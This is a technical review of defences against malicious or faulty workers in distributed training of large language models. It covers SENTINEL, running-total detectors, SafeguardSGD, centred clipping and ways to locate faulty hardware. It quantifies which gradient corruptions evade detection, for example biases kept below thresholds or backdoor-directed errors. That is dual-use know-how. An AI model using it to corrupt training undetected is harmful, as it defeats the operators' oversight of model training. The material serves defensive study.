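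Each flagged signal adds one to the worker's violation count, and the worker is banned after five violations. A deviation around 100 times the threshold leads to an immediate ban, while 100 consecutive clean steps remove one violation. The verifier also notifies later stages, so that they don't flag honest workers because of corrupted input, and it sends back the running average in place of the affected gradients.

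### What SENTINEL caught

The main experiment trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 5,000 steps, with 16 stages and eight workers per stage. The researchers simulated these 128 workers on a few eight-GPU servers. Two of the eight workers at each attacked stage were malicious, and only a quarter of the malicious workers were active at a time. The table gives results on one of three text collections.

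| Signal and corruption | Malicious workers banned | Share of bans that were correct | Average steps to a ban | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations: constant or random values | 100% | 100% | 6–7 | 3.81–3.83 | 7.8–11.8 |
| Activations: sign reversed | 100% | 100% | 6 | 3.82 | 4.11 |
| Activations: values from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 89% | 13 | 3.84 | 7.68 |
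| Activations: added noise | 92% | 85% | 15 | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Backward signals: random values | 100% | 100% | 1 | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Backward signals: values from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 100% | 7 | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Backward signals: noise within the normal spread | 75–79% | 100% | 102–230 | 3.94–3.97 | 4.17–4.22 |
| Backward signals: sign reversed | 0% | – | Never | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Backward signals: 1%, 10% or 30% of signs flipped | 0% | – | Never | 3.94–3.99 | 3.93–3.99 |

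Across more than 75 attack set-ups, SENTINEL was best at catching the attacks that would have raised the loss most. The researchers conclude that undetected attacks do little harm. That is broadly right for attacks meant to wreck the run. An unprotected run could end with a loss above 10, and no undetected attack in the table produced a loss close to that.

Still, the undetected attacks left the loss 0.07 to 0.17 higher than normal. When the researchers repeated two other attacks with five random seeds, the loss varied by only 0.004 to 0.008, so the increase was around ten to twenty times that variation or more. A developer would care about an increase of that size, but a quarter of the workers at each attacked stage caused it, and one worker among hundreds would probably do much less damage.

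The failure on reversed backward signals probably occurs because these signals are mostly noise around zero. Activations have a stable average, so a reversed activation lies far from it, but a reversed backward signal lies about as far from the average as the original did. All four distances are then nearly the same. The cosine in the illustrative run has the same problem, because an honest value of 0.024 is already close to zero.

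More varied tests gave lower scores. When three of eight workers at each attacked stage used randomly chosen attacks, SENTINEL banned 92% of the malicious workers, and 84% of its bans were correct. That works out to bans for 36 of 39 malicious workers and seven honest ones. On a 1.2-billion-parameter model, it banned none of the workers that added noise to activations or backward signals. When malicious workers sent delayed activations instead, most of the workers it banned were honest.

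The researchers also tested whether they needed all four distances. In the mixed test, the normalised Euclidean distance alone caught 75% of the malicious workers, but the final loss was 10.27. The mean absolute difference alone caught 89%, with a final loss of 3.88. A detector can therefore catch most malicious workers and still miss the ones that do the most damage.

Another test replaced the running average with the plain average of the workers' current signals. SENTINEL still banned every malicious worker, but 77% of its bans were wrong and the loss rose to 6.25. Xia and colleagues' check also compares workers at a single step, but this result doesn't count against it, because malicious signals shift a plain average and hardly move a median.

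A more realistic test used 128 separate cloud machines for 2,500 steps, with verification on 32 of the coordinating processes. Every ban was correct, and SENTINEL caught 75% of the malicious workers when they attacked only backward signals and 67% when they attacked both forward and backward signals. Training broke down without verification but not with it.

### What SENTINEL takes for granted

If a worker is already malicious at the first step, its warm-up values become part of the running average used as the baseline. Comparing a worker with the current median of the others doesn't depend on an honest warm-up, but it does require most of the others to be honest.

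SENTINEL also needs an honest majority at every stage. If more than half the workers at a stage look abnormal together, the verifier assumes that the data has changed and clears them all. The researchers calculate how many malicious workers, $b$, a run can tolerate if it assigns workers to stages at random. With $p$ stages of $d$ workers each, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if

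$$b \le \frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}}$$

For the 128-worker set-up and a 95% guarantee, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. The experiments had an honest majority because the researchers fixed the number of attackers per stage. With 64 workers at each of 16 stages, the formula allows 294 malicious workers out of 1,024. A large cluster with one captured node easily meets this condition.

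Trusted workers must run the first and last stages, which handle the text and compute the loss, because no verifier can check whether this work was done correctly. In the experiments, the workers running the first layer and the last two layers were always honest.

The verifiers check the signals between stages but not the weight gradients, which each stage's workers average among themselves in an all-reduce. A malicious worker could pass every check and then corrupt the all-reduce. Dolatabadi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and show that SENTINEL still works when two existing, more robust averaging methods replace the ordinary all-reduce. They also list hidden backdoors as a threat their method doesn't address.

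### How many false alarms to expect

A per-worker view multiplies the number of tests. Suppose an operator computes one score for each of 100 layers on each of 10,000 workers, or a million scores per step. If honest scores followed a bell curve, about two in a billion would fall more than six standard deviations from the centre:

$$10^6 \times 2\times10^{-9} = 0.002 \text{ false alarms per step}$$

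This is one false alarm every 500 steps, or about 20 a day at 10,000 steps a day.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | False alarms per step | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 5,700 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 20 |
| 7 | 0.0000026 | One every 39 days |

These averages hold even though the tests will be related. One strange batch of text can raise a worker's score in many layers at once, so the alarms would arrive in clusters, with longer quiet periods between them.

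Twenty false alarms a day could easily hide the real ones. In *Minder*, Deng, Shi and colleagues report about two machine faults of all kinds a day in a typical large training task. Silent corruption is much rarer. At the rate Lei and colleagues found on ByteDance's GPUs, a run with 10,000 GPUs would have one incident about every eight days, so engineers would see around 160 false alarms for each real one. Nobody knows the rate for malicious workers, but it is presumably lower still.

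Xia and colleagues' calibration suggests that honest scores don't follow a bell curve, so raising the threshold to seven may not solve the problem. Dividing their thresholds by 2.5 gives the largest score at each of 16 monitored points over 100 fault-free steps. These maxima ranged from 4 to 10, and six exceeded 6. Each point produced 600 scores (six workers for 100 steps), so at least six of the 9,600 honest scores, or one in 1,600, were above 6. At that rate, a million tests per step would produce about 600 false alarms. Part of the excess arises because the method drops the largest deviation from the window, which shrinks the estimated spread and inflates the scores by roughly a quarter. Correcting for that would still leave far more extreme scores than a bell curve predicts.

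Even their much higher final thresholds might be too low at scale. The complete system made 48 cross-worker comparisons per step and raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. At the same rate, a million comparisons per step would give about 13 false alarms per step. Because this estimate rests on a single alarm, the true rate could be 40 times lower or five times higher, but an operator still can't reuse a threshold from a six-GPU test at that scale.

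Setting thresholds from the large run's own scores and running fewer tests is safer. Checking four layers instead of 100 cuts the number of tests by a factor of 25, as does combining each worker's layer scores in groups of 25. Software can also filter alarms before a person sees them. NVIDIA's *core.rerun_state_machine* documents a tool that records which worker raised an unexpected result and repeats the calculation. The tool can classify the result as correct for that input, as it would for an odd batch of text. Another filter is to require several violations, as SENTINEL does, which works because honest outliers seldom recur on the same worker.

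### Who has to compute the statistic

All these calculations assume that the numbers are genuine. In Xia and colleagues' check, each GPU measures its own signal, which is reasonable for faulty hardware. But a malicious worker can measure one gradient and send another, so its own report can't be trusted.

Another machine must therefore compute the statistic from the data the worker sent. It must do so on the path the data takes into the average, because otherwise a worker could send correct values to be checked and corrupted values to be averaged. SENTINEL meets both conditions by routing all traffic between stages through its verifiers. These don't need GPUs, and in the paper's example they cost about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker. Routing traffic this way suits training over the internet, where links are already slow. GPUs in a data centre exchange data over much faster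 links, and sending everything through ordinary servers would probably slow them down.

For weight gradients, the simplest arrangement is a central server that receives every worker's gradient separately. Konstantinidis and colleagues note that research in their area generally assumes such a server exists and is reliable. They also cite an earlier proof that plain averaging, or any other linear way of combining gradients, can't withstand even one malicious worker. At scale, the server needs very high bandwidth. A model with 100 billion weights, stored as 32-bit numbers, has a gradient of 400 GB. With 1,024 replicas and 10,000 steps a day, the server would receive about 47 TB per second.

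The all-reduce avoids this load, and the neighbours in a ring-shaped all-reduce can still work out what one worker contributed. Each worker receives a partial sum $S_{i-1}$ from the worker before it, adds its own gradient, and passes on $S_i$. Apart from rounding,

$$g_i = S_i - S_{i-1}$$

The previous worker knows $S_{i-1}$ because it sent it, and the next worker knows $S_i$ because it received it. They don't need to exchange the full sums. If both multiply their sums by the same random matrix $A$ with far fewer rows than columns, a monitor can subtract the two short results:

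$$A g_i = A S_i - A S_{i-1}$$

The short vector approximately preserves lengths and angles. With $k$ rows, the error in an estimated cosine is about $1/\sqrt{k}$. A thousand rows would give an error of about 0.03, too large to distinguish 0.024 from −0.024. A million rows would reduce it to 0.001, and each neighbour would send the monitor about 4 MB per step instead of 400 GB.

This would require changing the communication software, which normally overwrites partial sums. The neighbours would have to keep their partial sums until the monitor announced the matrix, because a worker with access to the matrix in advance could choose an error that the matrix hides. The neighbours must also be honest, and workers on one node often sit next to each other in the ring. An operator who suspects whole nodes should therefore treat each node as a single contributor and take the two partial sums from the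 nodes on either side.

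## Adding up small deviations over many steps

Comparing workers within one step misses any error that is small relative to the normal differences between honest workers. A monitor can still find many of these errors by keeping a running total of each worker's deviations, as long as the faulty worker keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

At each step, the monitor takes the difference between replica $i$'s gradient and the mean of the others, and adds it to that replica's total:

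$$S_{T,i}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(g_{t,i}-\bar g_{t,-i}\right)$$

Subtracting the mean removes the true gradient, so an honest worker's total is almost entirely noise. That noise points in a new direction at every step and partly cancels, so the length of the total grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. A constant error doesn't cancel, so its total grows in proportion to $T$.

In the example run with 1,024 replicas, each replica's noise has length 30. If one replica also adds a constant error of length 10, the average gradient shifts by about 1% of the true gradient's length.

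| Steps added up | Length of an honest worker's total | Length of the corrupted worker's total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 32 | 1.05 |
| 25 | 150 | 292 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 300 | 1,044 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 949 | 10,044 | 10.6 |

At a single step, the corrupted gradient is only 5% longer than an honest one, which is within normal variation, but the difference becomes obvious when added up over 100 steps.

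### Two detection times

The number of steps needed to detect a malicious worker depends heavily on whether the monitor knows which direction to check. Suppose the noise is independent across steps and across the model's $d$ parameters, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each parameter. The malicious worker adds the same error, or bias, of length $c\sigma$ at every step. The worker's whole noise vector has length about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so with a billion parameters, a bias of $c=1$ is about 32,000 times shorter than the noise vector.

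If the monitor knows the direction of the bias, it measures only how far the total extends that way. The bias contributes $c\sigma T$, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. The worker stands out by five standard deviations when

$$\frac{c\sigma T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}} = c\sqrt{T} \ge 5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T \ge \left(\frac{5}{c}\right)^2$$

That takes 25 steps at $c=1$, whatever the size of the model.

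If the monitor doesn't know the direction, it can only check whether the total is too long. An honest total has an average squared length of $d\sigma^2T$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma^2T\sqrt{2d}$. The bias adds $c^2\sigma^2T^2$, so the condition becomes

$$\frac{c^2\sigma^2T^2}{\sigma^2T\sqrt{2d}} = \frac{c^2T}{\sqrt{2d}} \ge 5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T \ge \frac{5\sqrt{2d}}{c^2}$$

For a billion parameters, this is about 224,000 steps at $c=1$ and 2,240 steps at $c=10$. Training up to the largest K2-Horizon model took 450,000 steps in all, so the weaker bias would go unnoticed for about half of a run that long.

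A team can sometimes supply the direction. If it worries about insecure code, for example, it can calculate the gradient that would make the model write more insecure code and measure each worker's total deviation along that gradient, though it would have to recalculate the gradient as the weights change. Checking many directions requires a slightly higher threshold. Checking 1,024 workers along 1,000 directions takes about a million tests, which would give 0.3 false alarms per check at a threshold of five standard deviations if the noise followed a bell curve. At six standard deviations, false alarms would be very rare, and the detection time at $c=1$ would rise only from 25 steps to 36.

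### What real gradients change

The length check also needs a very accurate baseline. With a billion parameters, the expected random variation in an honest total's squared length is only 0.0045%. Real workers process different text, so their noise levels differ by much more. If the squared length of honest workers' noise differed persistently by 1%, detecting a bias of $c=10$ would take about 500,000 steps instead of 2,240.

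The monitor can avoid this problem by keeping separate totals for the two halves of the period and measuring how much they point the same way. Honest noise in one half is unrelated to noise in the other, whatever its size, but a constant bias appears in both. This method requires no baseline, but its detection time is $10\sqrt{d}/c^2$, or about 3,160 steps at $c=10$, which is 41% longer than the ideal figure.

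Real noise is also concentrated in far fewer directions than there are parameters. With the length of the bias and the length of the noise held fixed, this makes the length of the total vary more and hides the bias for longer. If $r$ is the bias's length as a share of the noise's length and $k$ is the effective number of directions, the detection time is

$$T \ge \frac{5\sqrt{2}}{r^2\sqrt{k}}$$

| Bias, as a share of the worker's noise | Noise spread over a billion directions | Noise behaving like 1,000 directions |
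|---|---|---|
| 0.003% ($c=1$) | 224,000 steps | 224 million steps |
| 0.03% ($c=10$) | 2,240 steps | 2.2 million steps |
| 1% | 3 steps | 2,240 steps |
| 10% | 1 step | 23 steps |

The right-hand column is probably closer to a real run, although the figure of 1,000 directions is an assumption. There, detecting the smallest biases takes longer than any training run, but a bias with a tenth of the noise's magnitude can still be detected within a few dozen steps.

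A single extreme batch can also distort a worker's total for a long time. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) warn in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that gradient noise in language tasks is typically heavy-tailed, meaning very large deviations occur more often than a bell curve predicts. In the illustrative run, one batch with 20 times the usual noise would lengthen an honest worker's 1,000-step total from 949 to about 1,120. Capping each step's deviation at a typical honest length before adding it would limit this effect.

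### Compressed totals

A running total is as large as the gradient. For a billion parameters stored as 32-bit numbers, that is 4 GB for each worker, or about 4 TB for 1,024 workers. A worker's neighbours could calculate compressed sketches during the all-reduce. These take much less space, and adding them up gives a sketch of the total.

After compression by a sketch with $k$ rows, the noise behaves as though it had only $k$ directions. If the original noise is spread evenly over $d$ parameters, detection therefore takes $\sqrt{d/k}$ times as long.

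| Rows in the sketch | Storage per worker | Steps to detect $c=10$ | Steps to detect $c=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 4 GB | 2,240 | 23 |
| 1 million | 4 MB | 71,000 | 710 |
| 10,000 | 40 kB | 710,000 | 7,100 |

A sketch with a million rows cuts storage by a factor of 1,000 but makes detection take 32 times as long. The slowdown would be much smaller if the noise behaved as though it had only 1,000 directions, because a million rows would capture nearly all of it. When the team already knows which direction it cares about, the neighbours can measure it exactly and send a single number, so no sketch is needed.

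Adding up sketches requires the same random matrix at every step. The neighbours must therefore keep the matrix secret from the monitored worker for the whole period. In a ring, each worker is also someone else's neighbour, so every monitored worker needs its own matrix.

### Excluding workers by their accumulated deviation

Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, turn these running totals into a training method called SafeguardSGD. "Byzantine" is the field's term for a worker that may send anything at all. A trusted central server receives each worker's gradient separately and keeps a total since the start of the current window:

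$$A_i=\sum_{k=t_0}^{t}\frac{g_{k,i}}{|\mathcal W_k|}$$

Here $t_0$ is the first step of the window and $\mathcal W_k$ is the set of workers not yet excluded at step $k$. The server looks for a central worker, whose total lies within a threshold $\mathfrak T$ of the totals of more than half the workers. It then excludes any worker whose total is more than $2\mathfrak T$ from the central worker's total, and averages only the gradients of the remaining workers. The threshold grows with the square root of the window's length, as accumulated honest noise does. The full method runs a short and a long window side by side.

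The proof assumes that fewer than half the workers are malicious and that the malicious workers stay the same. Honest workers must draw from the same data, and their gradients must never be more than a fixed distance from the true gradient. Under these conditions, the server very probably never excludes an honest worker. The simplest version of the method brings the true gradient's length below $\varepsilon$ in a number of steps proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

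$$\left(\alpha^2+\frac{1}{m}\right)\frac{1}{\varepsilon^4}$$

where $m$ is the number of workers and $\alpha$ is the malicious fraction. With one malicious worker among 1,024, $\alpha^2$ is a thousandth of $1/m$, so the bound rises by only 0.1%. A captured node with eight of those workers would raise it by 6%, and four malicious workers out of ten would make it 2.6 times as large. These are changes in an upper limit on the number of steps and don't predict the actual slowdown.

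Undetected workers do little harm to convergence because, over a window of $T$ steps, staying below the threshold limits their total push to growth proportional to $\sqrt{T}$. The push from the true gradient can grow in proportion to $T$, so the malicious share of the movement shrinks as the window gets longer.

The researchers tested the method by training a small image classifier, ResNet-20, with ten workers, four of them malicious. They used two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten categories and CIFAR-100 with a hundred. With honest workers alone, the model reached 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 68.0% on CIFAR-100. The table gives results for the two-window version of the method.

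| Corruption | Malicious workers excluded | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors within honest variation | All 4, within 150 steps | 91.8% | 68.0% |
| Reversed gradients | All 4, within 150 steps | 92.1% | 68.1% |
| Gradients from 1,000 steps earlier | None | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Gradients from wrongly labelled images | None | 92.4% | 68.8% |
| Errors tuned to stay below this method's thresholds | None | 89.3% | 60.0% |

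In the test where malicious workers kept their errors within honest variation, any two honest workers' totals were 5.3 to 6.3 apart at step 100, while an honest and a malicious worker's totals were already at least 12.5 apart. Under the same corruption, training with any of four methods that looked only at the current step reached at most 33.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Colluding workers have thus damaged training while staying within honest variation, but those tests used large minorities, such as four workers in ten, rather than one in thousands.

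The corruption tuned to the thresholds lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 8 points without getting any worker excluded. With slightly larger errors, the two-window method excluded one, two and four malicious workers in three runs on CIFAR-10, and accuracy recovered to 92.1%.

SafeguardSGD decides which workers to exclude at one step and applies the decision at the next, so a worker's first bad gradient always enters the average. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that a single enormous gradient can therefore ruin training beyond recovery. Limiting the size of each step's gradient as well as tracking the running totals would fix this.

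### Limiting workers with the help of their history

Karimireddy and colleagues' own method excludes nobody. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients, called worker momentum, instead of the latest gradient:

$$m_{t,i}=(1-\beta)\,g_{t,i}+\beta\, m_{t-1,i}$$

A malicious worker can still send anything, but the honest workers' vectors now lie closer together, because averaging cancels much of their noise. The server starts from its previous result $v$ and moves it towards the workers' vectors, limiting how far each one can pull:

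$$v \leftarrow v+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_{t,i}-v)\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert m_{t,i}-v\rVert}\right)$$

This method is called centred clipping. No worker can move the result by more than $\tau/n$ in one pass, however large the vector it sends.

Averaging over time with momentum reduces the length of honest noise by a factor of $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$. In the illustrative run, it would fall from 30 to 6.9 at $\beta=0.9$ and to 2.1 at $\beta=0.99$. This is as good as adding up 19 steps at $\beta=0.9$, or 199 steps at $\beta=0.99$. Momentum gives older steps less and less weight, so its sensitivity doesn't keep growing as training continues, unlike that of an unlimited running total.

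The reduction in noise matters for proofs as well as for detection. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, examine a condition that many proofs about single-step methods rely on:

$$\kappa^2\,\mathbb E\lVert G-\mathbb E[G]\rVert^2<\lVert \mathbb E[G]\rVert^2$$

Here $G$ is an honest worker's gradient and $\kappa$ depends on the averaging rule and the number of malicious workers. The noise must therefore be small compared with the true gradient. In the illustrative run, the noise's squared length is 900 times the true gradient's, so the condition would hold only if $\kappa$ were below 1/30. The researchers found that no rule satisfies the condition once workers add random noise to protect private data. They also point to a later analysis with a more general definition of resilience, so failing this condition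 doesn't prove that a method is unsafe.

Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that, on some problems, a server that keeps no history of which worker sent which gradient can never reach the best solution, however long it trains. Their theorem requires at least $4(1+\log t)$ malicious workers over $t$ steps. For 240,000 steps, that is 54 workers if the logarithm is natural. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a single captured node with eight workers could defeat every method that keeps no history.

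With momentum, their main guarantee limits the average squared length of the true gradient over $T$ steps to roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ now stands for the variance of a worker's whole gradient and $\delta$ is the malicious fraction. It assumes the same data for every worker and a fixed set of malicious workers. The noise only needs a limited variance, which suits heavy-tailed gradients better than SafeguardSGD's fixed limit does.

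Under the rough formula, one malicious worker among 1,024 raises the bound by only 41%. But the full theorem multiplies $\delta$ by a constant, which is 4,000 for centred clipping, so the same worker makes the bound at least 63 times larger. The researchers say they didn't try to find the smallest possible constant, so the true effect is probably much smaller. Still, the theorem alone gives an operator little assurance about a real run.

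In their main experiments, the researchers trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 5 of them malicious (11 for one kind of corruption). Momentum generally improved every averaging rule, and centred clipping performed best in almost all tests. These results are encouraging, but the proof for centred clipping covers at most 10% malicious workers, a smaller share than was used here.

### Tests on language models

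Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, tested worker momentum on a 38-million-parameter language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. They used four kinds of corruption and five random seeds. The server approximated the geometric median of the workers' momentum, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The Muon optimizer, which rescales each weight matrix's update, then applied the result.

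Under corruption, the model trained with Muon predicted held-out text better than the models trained with two simpler optimizers. All of them used the same worker momentum and the same way of combining workers, so the comparison doesn't show how much the history contributed. The researchers measured only the final model's performance and didn't try to identify the malicious workers, so the test gives no detection times.

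Dolatabadi and colleagues report larger and longer tests of SENTINEL, which bans workers after repeated violations. In one, they trained a 4-billion-parameter language model for 5,000 steps. In the longer tests, with 37.5% of the workers at each stage malicious, detection F1 stayed above 81%. F1 is a score that drops for both missed malicious workers and wrong accusations. This is evidence that tracking workers over time can work on language models, but SENTINEL checks the signals between pipeline stages and doesn't add up weight gradients. A run with one corrupting worker among thousands would need a separate test, because that worker would affect the model less and there would be many more honest workers to accuse by mistake.

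### What a convergence guarantee covers

Under a convergence guarantee, training will reach a point where the true gradient is small. SafeguardSGD's stronger theorem also rules out points where the loss could still fall steeply in some direction. Both guarantees concern the average loss over the honest workers' data, and many different models can satisfy them.

In the illustrative run, suppose a malicious worker adds a constant error that accumulates over 1,000 steps to a length of about 949, the same as honest noise. The worker's total is then 41% longer than an honest worker's, which might or might not trigger an alarm. After averaging over 1,024 replicas, the error moves the sum of the updates by only 0.93. Over the same steps, the true gradient could move the sum by 1,000, and the honest noise left after averaging could move it by about 30. The error is therefore unlikely to affect the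 overall loss.

The accumulated error could still affect a narrow behaviour, because all of it can point in the direction that changes that behaviour. Data-poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues showed that a tiny share of the training data can be enough to create a backdoor, although they didn't test hidden gradient errors. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoor attacks as a separate problem and don't claim to solve it.

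Even in ordinary image classification, an attack can harm some categories much more than the average suggests. In an experiment by Malinovsky and colleagues, 5 of 25 workers were malicious and each honest worker had different data. One attack reduced average accuracy across categories from 88.0% to 74.0%, and accuracy on the worst category from 72.4% to 25.1%. Their theorem limits the gradient of the overall loss but not the harm to any single category.

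For a defender worried about a particular behaviour, measuring the total deviation along a known direction is therefore more useful than the convergence guarantee. This only helps if the team has thought of the behaviour in advance.

### Uneven data

If one honest worker always reads different text from the others, its gradient has a constant bias too. The summed bias grows with $T$ and eventually looks like corruption. In the illustrative run, a persistent honest difference of length 10 would produce exactly the same table as the malicious error. Summing over more steps measures the difference more precisely but doesn't show its cause.

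Malinovsky and colleagues' theorem makes this limit explicit. However long training continues, the bound on the average gradient length includes a remaining error of

$$\frac{4c\delta\zeta}{1-4c\delta B}$$

In this formula, $c\delta$ measures how accurately the server combines the workers' updates, $\zeta$ is the constant part of the disagreement between honest workers, and $B$ is the part that grows with the true gradient. Momentum reduces random noise but not $\zeta$. In the worst case $c\delta$ is at least a half, so this proof can't guarantee a negligible error even when very few workers are malicious.

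Their experiments show the same pattern. With 8 of 25 workers malicious, accuracy was 69.1% when the honest workers had very different mixtures of images, 86.9% when the mixtures were more similar, and 90.1% when they were nearly the same.

Methods that favour the typical worker can also damage training when no worker is malicious. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, where half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and the rest became steadily rarer. Median-based methods learned only the two most common digits and stopped at 75% accuracy. This was an extreme case because each worker processed one image at a time. When training a language model, a server could similarly treat gradients from a rare language or subject as outliers and stop the model from learning it.

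Shuffling the text thoroughly across workers turns persistent differences between their data into random noise, which cancels out over many steps. Developers who control all the data can do this easily. If a worker must keep its own data source, the monitor should compare it only with workers that read similar text.

### Reassigned workers

Both methods depend on knowing that the same machine sent all the gradients in a running total. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if the set of malicious workers can change at each step, their impossibility result applies to every algorithm, including those that keep a history. They suggest registering all participants beforehand.

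In a data centre, operators should keep a running total for each physical machine rather than each rank number, because software may give a process a new rank number after a restart, and the total could then mix the work of two machines. They should also add up the totals of all the workers on a node when those workers hold complete replicas. If eight workers on one node send the same bias, combining their totals cuts the detection time by a factor of eight.

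SafeguardSGD can tolerate some reassignment by clearing its totals and readmitting every worker at the end of each long window. Allen-Zhu and colleagues reset it every six passes over the data, or 3,000 steps, and accuracy stayed good. But each reset also discards evidence, so a steady bias can stay just below the threshold in every window while its total effect grows with the number of windows.

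Detection doesn't need a long history if several workers process the same data, as in the scheme by Konstantinidis and colleagues. One version of the scheme changes the assignments at every step so that each malicious worker soon disagrees with many others. It detected all the malicious workers within about five steps in tests where the adversaries were randomly chosen, had limited ability to collude and changed only every few steps.

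### Corruption that comes and goes

Adding up deviations over too many steps can hide a short period of corruption. In the illustrative run, an error of length 10 that lasts for 100 steps makes the total for those steps 3.5 times its normal length. The same 100-step error makes the total over a 10,000-step window only 5% longer.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues showed that an attack can defeat an older method that adds up gradients over the entire run. Four of ten workers sent bad gradients for five consecutive passes over the data and behaved honestly the rest of the time. Their totals stayed within the range of an honest worker's, so the method didn't exclude them. Depending on when the corruption began, the model's weights became undefined or its accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing.

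A monitor can run windows of several lengths at once, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, to catch both short bursts and weaker errors that persist and need a longer window to detect. With million-row sketches, each extra window takes only another 4 MB per worker. Windows should also overlap, because a burst that crosses the boundary between two windows would otherwise be split between them.

Adding up more steps does not help detect an error that points in an unrelated direction at every step, because such an error accumulates like an honest worker's noise. The summed deviation stays about 5% longer than an honest worker's whether the monitor adds up 100 steps or 10,000. These errors also largely cancel in the model's weights, so they should damage the overall loss much less than a steady error of the same size.

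## Identifying and excluding the responsible worker

A loss spike or a high running total may point to a bad machine, but engineers still have to work out which one is responsible and decide whether to remove it. To find faulty hardware, they repeat the same calculation on different machines and look for the one whose answer differs. This works only if the error recurs during the repeat, and a malicious worker can choose when to send wrong values.

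### Running one job on every node

*The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) describes an early investigation at Adept, an AI company, after the loss in a large run suddenly became undefined. The engineers restarted from the last good checkpoint on the same machines, and the loss became undefined again at a different step. The change of step suggested a hardware fault but didn't prove one, because ordinary runs don't repeat exactly.

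The engineers then switched to deterministic mode, in which correct hardware gives bit-identical results. The repeated runs matched exactly until the loss became undefined, again at different steps. In one run, the loss instead differed slightly from all the previous runs. Nobody would have noticed such an error in ordinary training, and the memory's error counters showed nothing unusual.

To find the faulty node, the team ran the deterministic job separately on every node and waited for one to produce a different result. One did so within 1,000 seconds. After the team replaced it, the main job ran for weeks without an undefined loss. In the engineers' experience, a faulty node usually made its first error within 1,000 seconds and almost never took longer than 10,000.

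Later studies found faults that are much harder to reproduce. Lei and colleagues ran a small training job 50 times on a GPU with a known fault, and only one run gave a different loss. Kambli's *How-To Detect Silent Data Corruption in Distributed Training Jobs*, a support guide from the cloud provider Crusoe, recommends two or three repeats. If each run has a 1-in-50 chance of showing the fault, three repeats would miss it 94% of the time, and engineers would need about 150 for a 95% chance of seeing it.

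Comparing the machines' weights can also mislead. Elsen and colleagues found that a third of their machines had one checksum and the other two-thirds had another, and they couldn't tell which group was right. A majority vote could have identified the healthy machines as faulty, because in the last stage of a ring all-reduce, one corrupted copy of a finished sum can reach every machine further round the ring.

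### Narrowing a large cluster down

Kambli's guide suggests swapping one node at a time. Its example is a 23-node job whose loss diverged whenever one particular node was included. This method would take far too long with more than a thousand nodes.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that tries simpler remedies first. It removes machines with obvious faults, restarts the job in case the problem was temporary, and undoes recent code changes. It searches for a hidden fault only if training still fails, by replaying the job on small groups of machines. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, 1.23% of failures required this search.

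The search divides the machines into groups in two different ways. Suppose there are $z$ machines in groups of $m$, which gives $n = z/m$ groups. In the first replay, machine $x$ belongs to group $\lfloor x/m \rfloor$, so each group holds neighbouring machines. In the second replay it belongs to group $x \bmod n$, which spreads neighbours across different groups. If group $a$ fails in the first replay and group $b$ in the second, the faulty machine satisfies

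$$\left\lfloor \frac{x}{m} \right\rfloor = a \quad\text{and}\quad x \bmod n = b$$

In the researchers' example, 24 machines form six groups of four. Machine 13 shares its first group with machines 12, 14 and 15, and its second with machines 1, 7 and 19, so it is the only machine in both. Two replays always identify exactly one machine when the group size $m$ is no larger than the number of groups $n$, so 1,200 machines in groups of eight would also need only two.

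The method assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is typical of silent corruption. If machines 2 and 13 both failed, two groups would fail in each replay, and machines 1, 2, 13 and 14 would all be suspects. An adversary who controls several nodes could produce this result. If the errors recur, engineers can test the four machines separately to identify the faulty ones.

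Occasionally, the location of the corrupted weights points to the faulty machine. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* describes a case in which 32 consecutive weights, out of 2 trillion, suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers looked up which server handled those weights and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. If the error had entered through the averaged gradient, the lookup would have pointed to the same position in every replica instead of a single machine.

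### Replaying the exact workload

ByteRobust's replay uses fewer layers than the real model. Zheng and colleagues argue against simplifying the job in this way, because defective GPUs often fail only on particular operations and ranges of values. They studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Ten had failed offline tests that used real training workloads, and 13 had interrupted live training jobs. Hardware counters, temperatures and clock speeds looked the same on the defective GPUs as on healthy ones.

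Standard tests performed poorly on these faults. In a separate comparison, vendor tools found 30% of defective GPUs, a popular stress test found 20%, and a method that searches for inputs likely to expose faults found 37.5%.

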